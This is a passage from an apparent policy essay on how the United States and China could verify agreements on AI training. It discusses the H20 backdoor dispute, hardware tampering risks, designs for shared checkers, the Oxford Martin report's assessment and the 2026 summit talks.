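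Leaks are harder to prevent when verifying AI than when verifying warheads. A data centre constantly handles new secrets, so a rigged device has many chances to leak them, whereas a warhead's design rarely changes and inspectors only need to examine it occasionally.

### China and the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator referred to calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips, which the Chip Security Act would require. It also cited American experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

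Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor through which someone could access or control them. China published no evidence of one, but Nvidia could not prove its denial. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin School report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, considers it infeasible to verify the entire structure of an advanced chip. Methods for doing so may exist, but they would destroy the chip.

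Chinese policy hardened over the following months. In August 2025 officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, according to the Financial Times. By November, new data centres with state funding reportedly had to use Chinese AI chips. A year later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own chips (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

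Beijing also wants customers for Chinese chipmakers, so security may be only part of its motive. Whatever the motive, a government that discourages its companies from using American chips for ordinary work is unlikely to accept one for verifying its most sensitive work. The United States would be just as reluctant to rely on a report signed by a chip from Huawei, whose equipment it has shut out of its telephone networks.

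Both governments also know that such tampering happens. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than a hundred countries, and rigged the machines so they could read the messages. The Soviet Union and China never became customers. In August 2025 journalists reported that US officials had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The trackers were separate from the chips, but they show that a state can get access to equipment on its way to a buyer.

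### National algorithms

Rival states may also disagree about which cryptographic algorithms to use. China's Cryptography Law, in force since 2020, sets rules for encrypting state secrets and for using commercial encryption in important systems. China has its own standards, including SM2 for signatures and SM3 for hashing. Russia also has national standards for both, and US federal agencies must use NIST-approved methods.

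These rules exist partly to protect domestic suppliers and partly for security. In 2006 NIST standardised a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Researchers soon pointed out that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret that let them predict its output. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had done this, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014. China began collecting proposals for its own post-quantum algorithms in 2025, so China and the United States may replace elliptic curves with different algorithms.

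A shared verification system could use both sets of standards. A developer would commit to its training records with SHA-256 and again with SM3, using a separate random number for each. To swap the records later, the developer would have to find a false version that matches both hashes, so the verifier is protected if either function is secure. However, the developer's records stay hidden only if neither hash reveals them. This extra risk is small with good hash functions and long random numbers.

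Double signatures work similarly. The verifier accepts a report only if it carries a valid signature under each country's method, so a forger would have to break both. This would help little if both methods shared a weakness. SM2 uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, the type that Valsorda suspects is much weaker than people thought. Each additional signature also gives a rigged chip another place to hide data.

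Disagreement over algorithms is therefore a minor problem that engineers can mostly solve. Anyone can study a published algorithm, and thousands of researchers do. The chip that runs the algorithm is a much bigger problem.

### Building a checker that both sides could use

Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid relying on a foreign chip. The main test of each is whether it would withstand a state that can interfere with factories, deliveries and installation.

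Anyone can check an open design such as OpenTitan, but the factory could still make a chip that differs from it. Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that such a change can be almost invisible. They altered only the chemical treatment of existing transistors, without adding wires or components, and weakened a random number generator so badly that an attacker could guess its output.

Better microscopes make it easier to check a chip against its design, at least with older technology. Puschner and colleagues (2023) took four chips apart, photographed their layers and compared the pictures with design files in which they had hidden 40 small differences. They found 37 and missed three, all in the most modern chip, which used 28-nanometre technology, several generations behind current AI chips. The four chips together contained about 1.5 million basic building blocks, while a single H100 has 80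 billion transistors. An open design is therefore useful for a small security chip from an old production line, but of little use for a GPU.

Destroying a chip to inspect it is acceptable if there are plenty of identical ones. Suppose two states need ten network taps. They order 100, choose ten at random to install, and take the other 90 apart. If a saboteur has rigged one tap, inspectors have a 90% chance of finding it. A saboteur who needs two rigged taps has less than a 1% chance of getting both installed and none examined.

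If the saboteur changes all 100 taps in a way that no microscope can detect, examining 90 of them doesn't help. Random selection also fails if someone swaps a tap after the draw, so both sides have to guard the ten from then on. Neither side may control the draw, so they can each commit to a random number and then combine the two, as in the gateway that hashes a data centre's traffic.

**A checker from each side.** Each state could instead bring its own equipment, as in the sealed area for rerunning work, and accept a result only when both sets of equipment produce it. The inspected state can't fake a pass, because the inspector's equipment would show a different result. But the inspector's equipment has access to secrets and might leak them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats every foreign chip as permanently untrusted, even after an inspection, and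 suggests that inspectors from different backgrounds watch one another.

Supply-chain tampering is less of a threat here because a state can use its own suppliers for its own checker, but few supply chains are purely national. American and Chinese computers may contain memory from the same Korean factory, or parts designed with the same software. An attacker can also practice on a replica of the equipment and wait until the attack works reliably before using it.

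Requiring the computers to agree creates another weakness, because a state that is about to fail a check can make its own computer return a different answer and blame a fault. The state does not pass, but it delays the result and confuses the evidence. The states' agreement would have to limit how often a state can do this, for instance by treating a third unexplained mismatch in a year as a failed inspection.

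Baker and colleagues suggested a small data centre that both sides guard. Harack and colleagues also want states to build and run a neutral one together. Location is a political problem because whoever controls the territory could seize the building and the secrets in it. A third country might be more acceptable, but its government would become a target for both sides.

Joint construction carries a risk of hidden surveillance devices. In the 1980s the United States let Soviet workers make concrete parts for its new embassy in Moscow away from the site. In 1985 it stopped work after finding listening devices throughout the structure. American workers eventually replaced the top floors, using materials from the United States. A neutral data centre would need similar care with every cable and power supply. Running each test on both American and Chinese GPUs would make it hard to falsify a result,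 but a rigged GPU might still leak data.

The most promising approach is to use simple components that people can fully understand for the sensitive work. The glass splitters in the proposed gateway are one example. For warhead inspections, Kütt and Glaser (2019) built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1975 processor later used in the Apple II home computer. It has only a few thousand transistors, large enough to see under an ordinary microscope. It was also released decades before anyone could have guessed that it would be used to check warheads, so nobody had a reason to rig it for that.

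An AI data centre needs much faster equipment. A 100-gigabit connection carries 12.5 billion bytes a second, while the original 6502 processor ran at about one million cycles a second. Even if each 6502 could hash one byte per cycle, hashing that traffic would take 12,500 of them. Designers therefore have to use modern chips for hashing and can keep only the surrounding parts simple.

None of these methods is enough alone against a state with a good intelligence service. If they were combined, that state would have to defeat its rival's own equipment, a random draw and human guards at the same time. The combination could plausibly be enough for a network tap with a single narrow task, but it is much less likely to be enough for an enforcement chip like FlexHEG, which would have access to everything and could stop the AI chip.

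### What the Oxford report considers verifiable

Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They prefer equipment outside the AI chip. Engineers might design, build and install it with as little as several months of focused work, and older factories could make it while people from both sides watch. New features inside AI chips would take years, need help from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, and leave each side wondering what else the features do.

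The report makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It supposes that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss, that better algorithms quickly reduce the computing needed, that armies and spies use AI for secret work, and that treaties have to cover even that work. It then rates examples of five types of agreement:

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
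|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting computing emergencies and responding | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

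The political limits apply because a state that gives away knowledge or chips can't be sure how the recipient will use them. Pooling resources is easier because the partners run a project together and can see what happens to their contributions. Weapons are the hardest case because they move around and contain military secrets, and no army wants a rival's device inside its weapons.

The report's most important finding is its conditional "yes" for data centres. States would have to install verification hardware throughout their data centres, build the neutral data centre, and let each other inspect and monitor the equipment. One of the report's two routes uses confidential computing features that many chips already have. The other uses network equipment, and the report does not settle how expensive or difficult that would be at scale. Ideally states would use both, so that a failure of one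 company's keys would not make the whole system fail.

Confidential computing could start sooner, but it is the weaker route for verification between the United States and China because Beijing would have to trust keys that an American vendor controls. The network route fits the evidence from the H20 better because neither side has to rely on the other's AI chips for proof of compliance.

The five-year timeline also depends on serious effort. More than a year after the report appeared, there is more research, but no government has started to equip its data centres for foreign inspection, so for now the deadline keeps moving back.

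Some of the report's advice would cost little to follow in the meantime. States could keep AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that later inspections are less intrusive. They could also study data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors would check before an army moved them to a secret location. Monitoring would then have to keep working without revealing the location, and nobody has shown how to do this reliably.

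### The US–China talks

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, though on a much smaller scale. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, described the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that China also spoke of jointly preventing the misuse of AI. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the visit brought no major breakthroughs, but the leaders also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

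The US and China agreed to set up an incident channel, but the White House did not explain what counts as an incident. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). By mid-November, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). In the EconoTimes article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that cooperation might start with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

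The next exchange was due in November, around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described what he expected: sharing good practice on testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgement in command, and having a direct line for warnings about serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reported the speech, mentions no plan to check whether either side keeps its promises.

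After meeting Xi on 19 November, Trump said they favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Three days earlier, his government had tightened the limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Their public positions were far apart on the day they met, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows.

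Bessent reported the most specific result on 20 November, when he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that this and other safeguards would remain in place despite the competition between the two countries. Reuters' account, like the other reports from Shenzhen, describes no way of verifying the agreement.

Harack and colleagues rate promises of that kind as the hardest to check. A general could produce a log in which an officer approved every strike, but it would not show whether the officer had time to think or whether the army had another system without a log. Leaders may prefer such promises because they require little of them and no inspectors. A limit on training in data centres would be far easier to verify, but neither leader has proposed one.

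Researchers from both countries are already discussing verification outside government. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Safe AI Forum with Chinese and Western co-authors, sorts the methods into oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It says that the methods differ in maturity and need more testing, and calls for research that both sides can trust. The paper was published five days after the summit, so it may at least help to prepare a later round.

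### How much cheating would matter

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable pact doesn't depend on trust but would need shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Arms control offers some support for this. The first US–Soviet limits on nuclear missiles, in 1972, had no on-site inspections. Each side counted the other's silos and submarines by satellite and promised not to interfere with this monitoring.

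Governments also accepted that they would miss small violations. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, argued in the 1980s that verification is good enough if it detects a violation that matters militarily in time to respond. By his standard, a few hidden missiles among thousands were tolerable. Cryptographers have a similar idea. Aumann and Lindell point out that a cheat who has to stay undetected will give up if

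chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.

If a state would gain 10 from cheating and lose 40 from being exposed, any chance of detection above 25% is enough to deter it. Imperfect taps and occasional inspections could reach that level, especially with support from spies and satellites.

By the same formula, even certain detection will not deter a state that expects to gain 100 from cheating and lose 40 if exposed. A state might see the stakes this way if it believed that a secret training run would give it a lasting lead over everyone else. Nitze's standard also gets harder to meet as AI needs less computing power, because smaller violations become dangerous. A hidden site with 5,000 chips has 2.5% of the computing power of a data centre with 200,000. If better algorithms let a developer do the same work with a fortieth of the computing power, the hidden site would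 be as capable as the data centre was before.

Those who expect states to refuse can point to biological weapons. The 1972 convention that banned them had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme for years after signing. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that inspections would expose the secrets of its drug companies and defence research without reliably catching cheats. AI companies and armies could make the same two arguments. Like germs, AI models have many legitimate uses, and a thief can copy one in hours.

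Current politics also makes refusal more likely. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new chip limits as a test of a fragile détente. Washington rejects anything resembling global governance, and Beijing is moving its data centres away from American hardware. Neither has much reason to open its data centres when no agreement exists.

The two cases involve different equipment, though. States have accepted devices that they could understand and inspections whose scope they had agreed in advance, and they backed both with intelligence. They have had good reason to refuse complicated foreign devices with access to their secrets. If the United States and China come to want limits on AI training, they will probably accept chip counts, guarded network taps and a checker from each side, but probably not a sealed foreign processor that can switch off their data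 centres. They will probably also accept that some small violations will go undetected. If they want limits on military AI, they may have to rely mostly on intelligence to verify them.

A serious accident could change their minds, and so could evidence that the equipment works. Gathering that evidence doesn't require a treaty. Britain and Norway practised verification on a cobalt source in place of a warhead, and American and Chinese engineers could practise on a model with freely available weights. Each team would try to smuggle data past the other's taps and to fake the results. Neither would risk revealing a secret, and both governments would learn how much they could trust the equipment before they had to rely on it.
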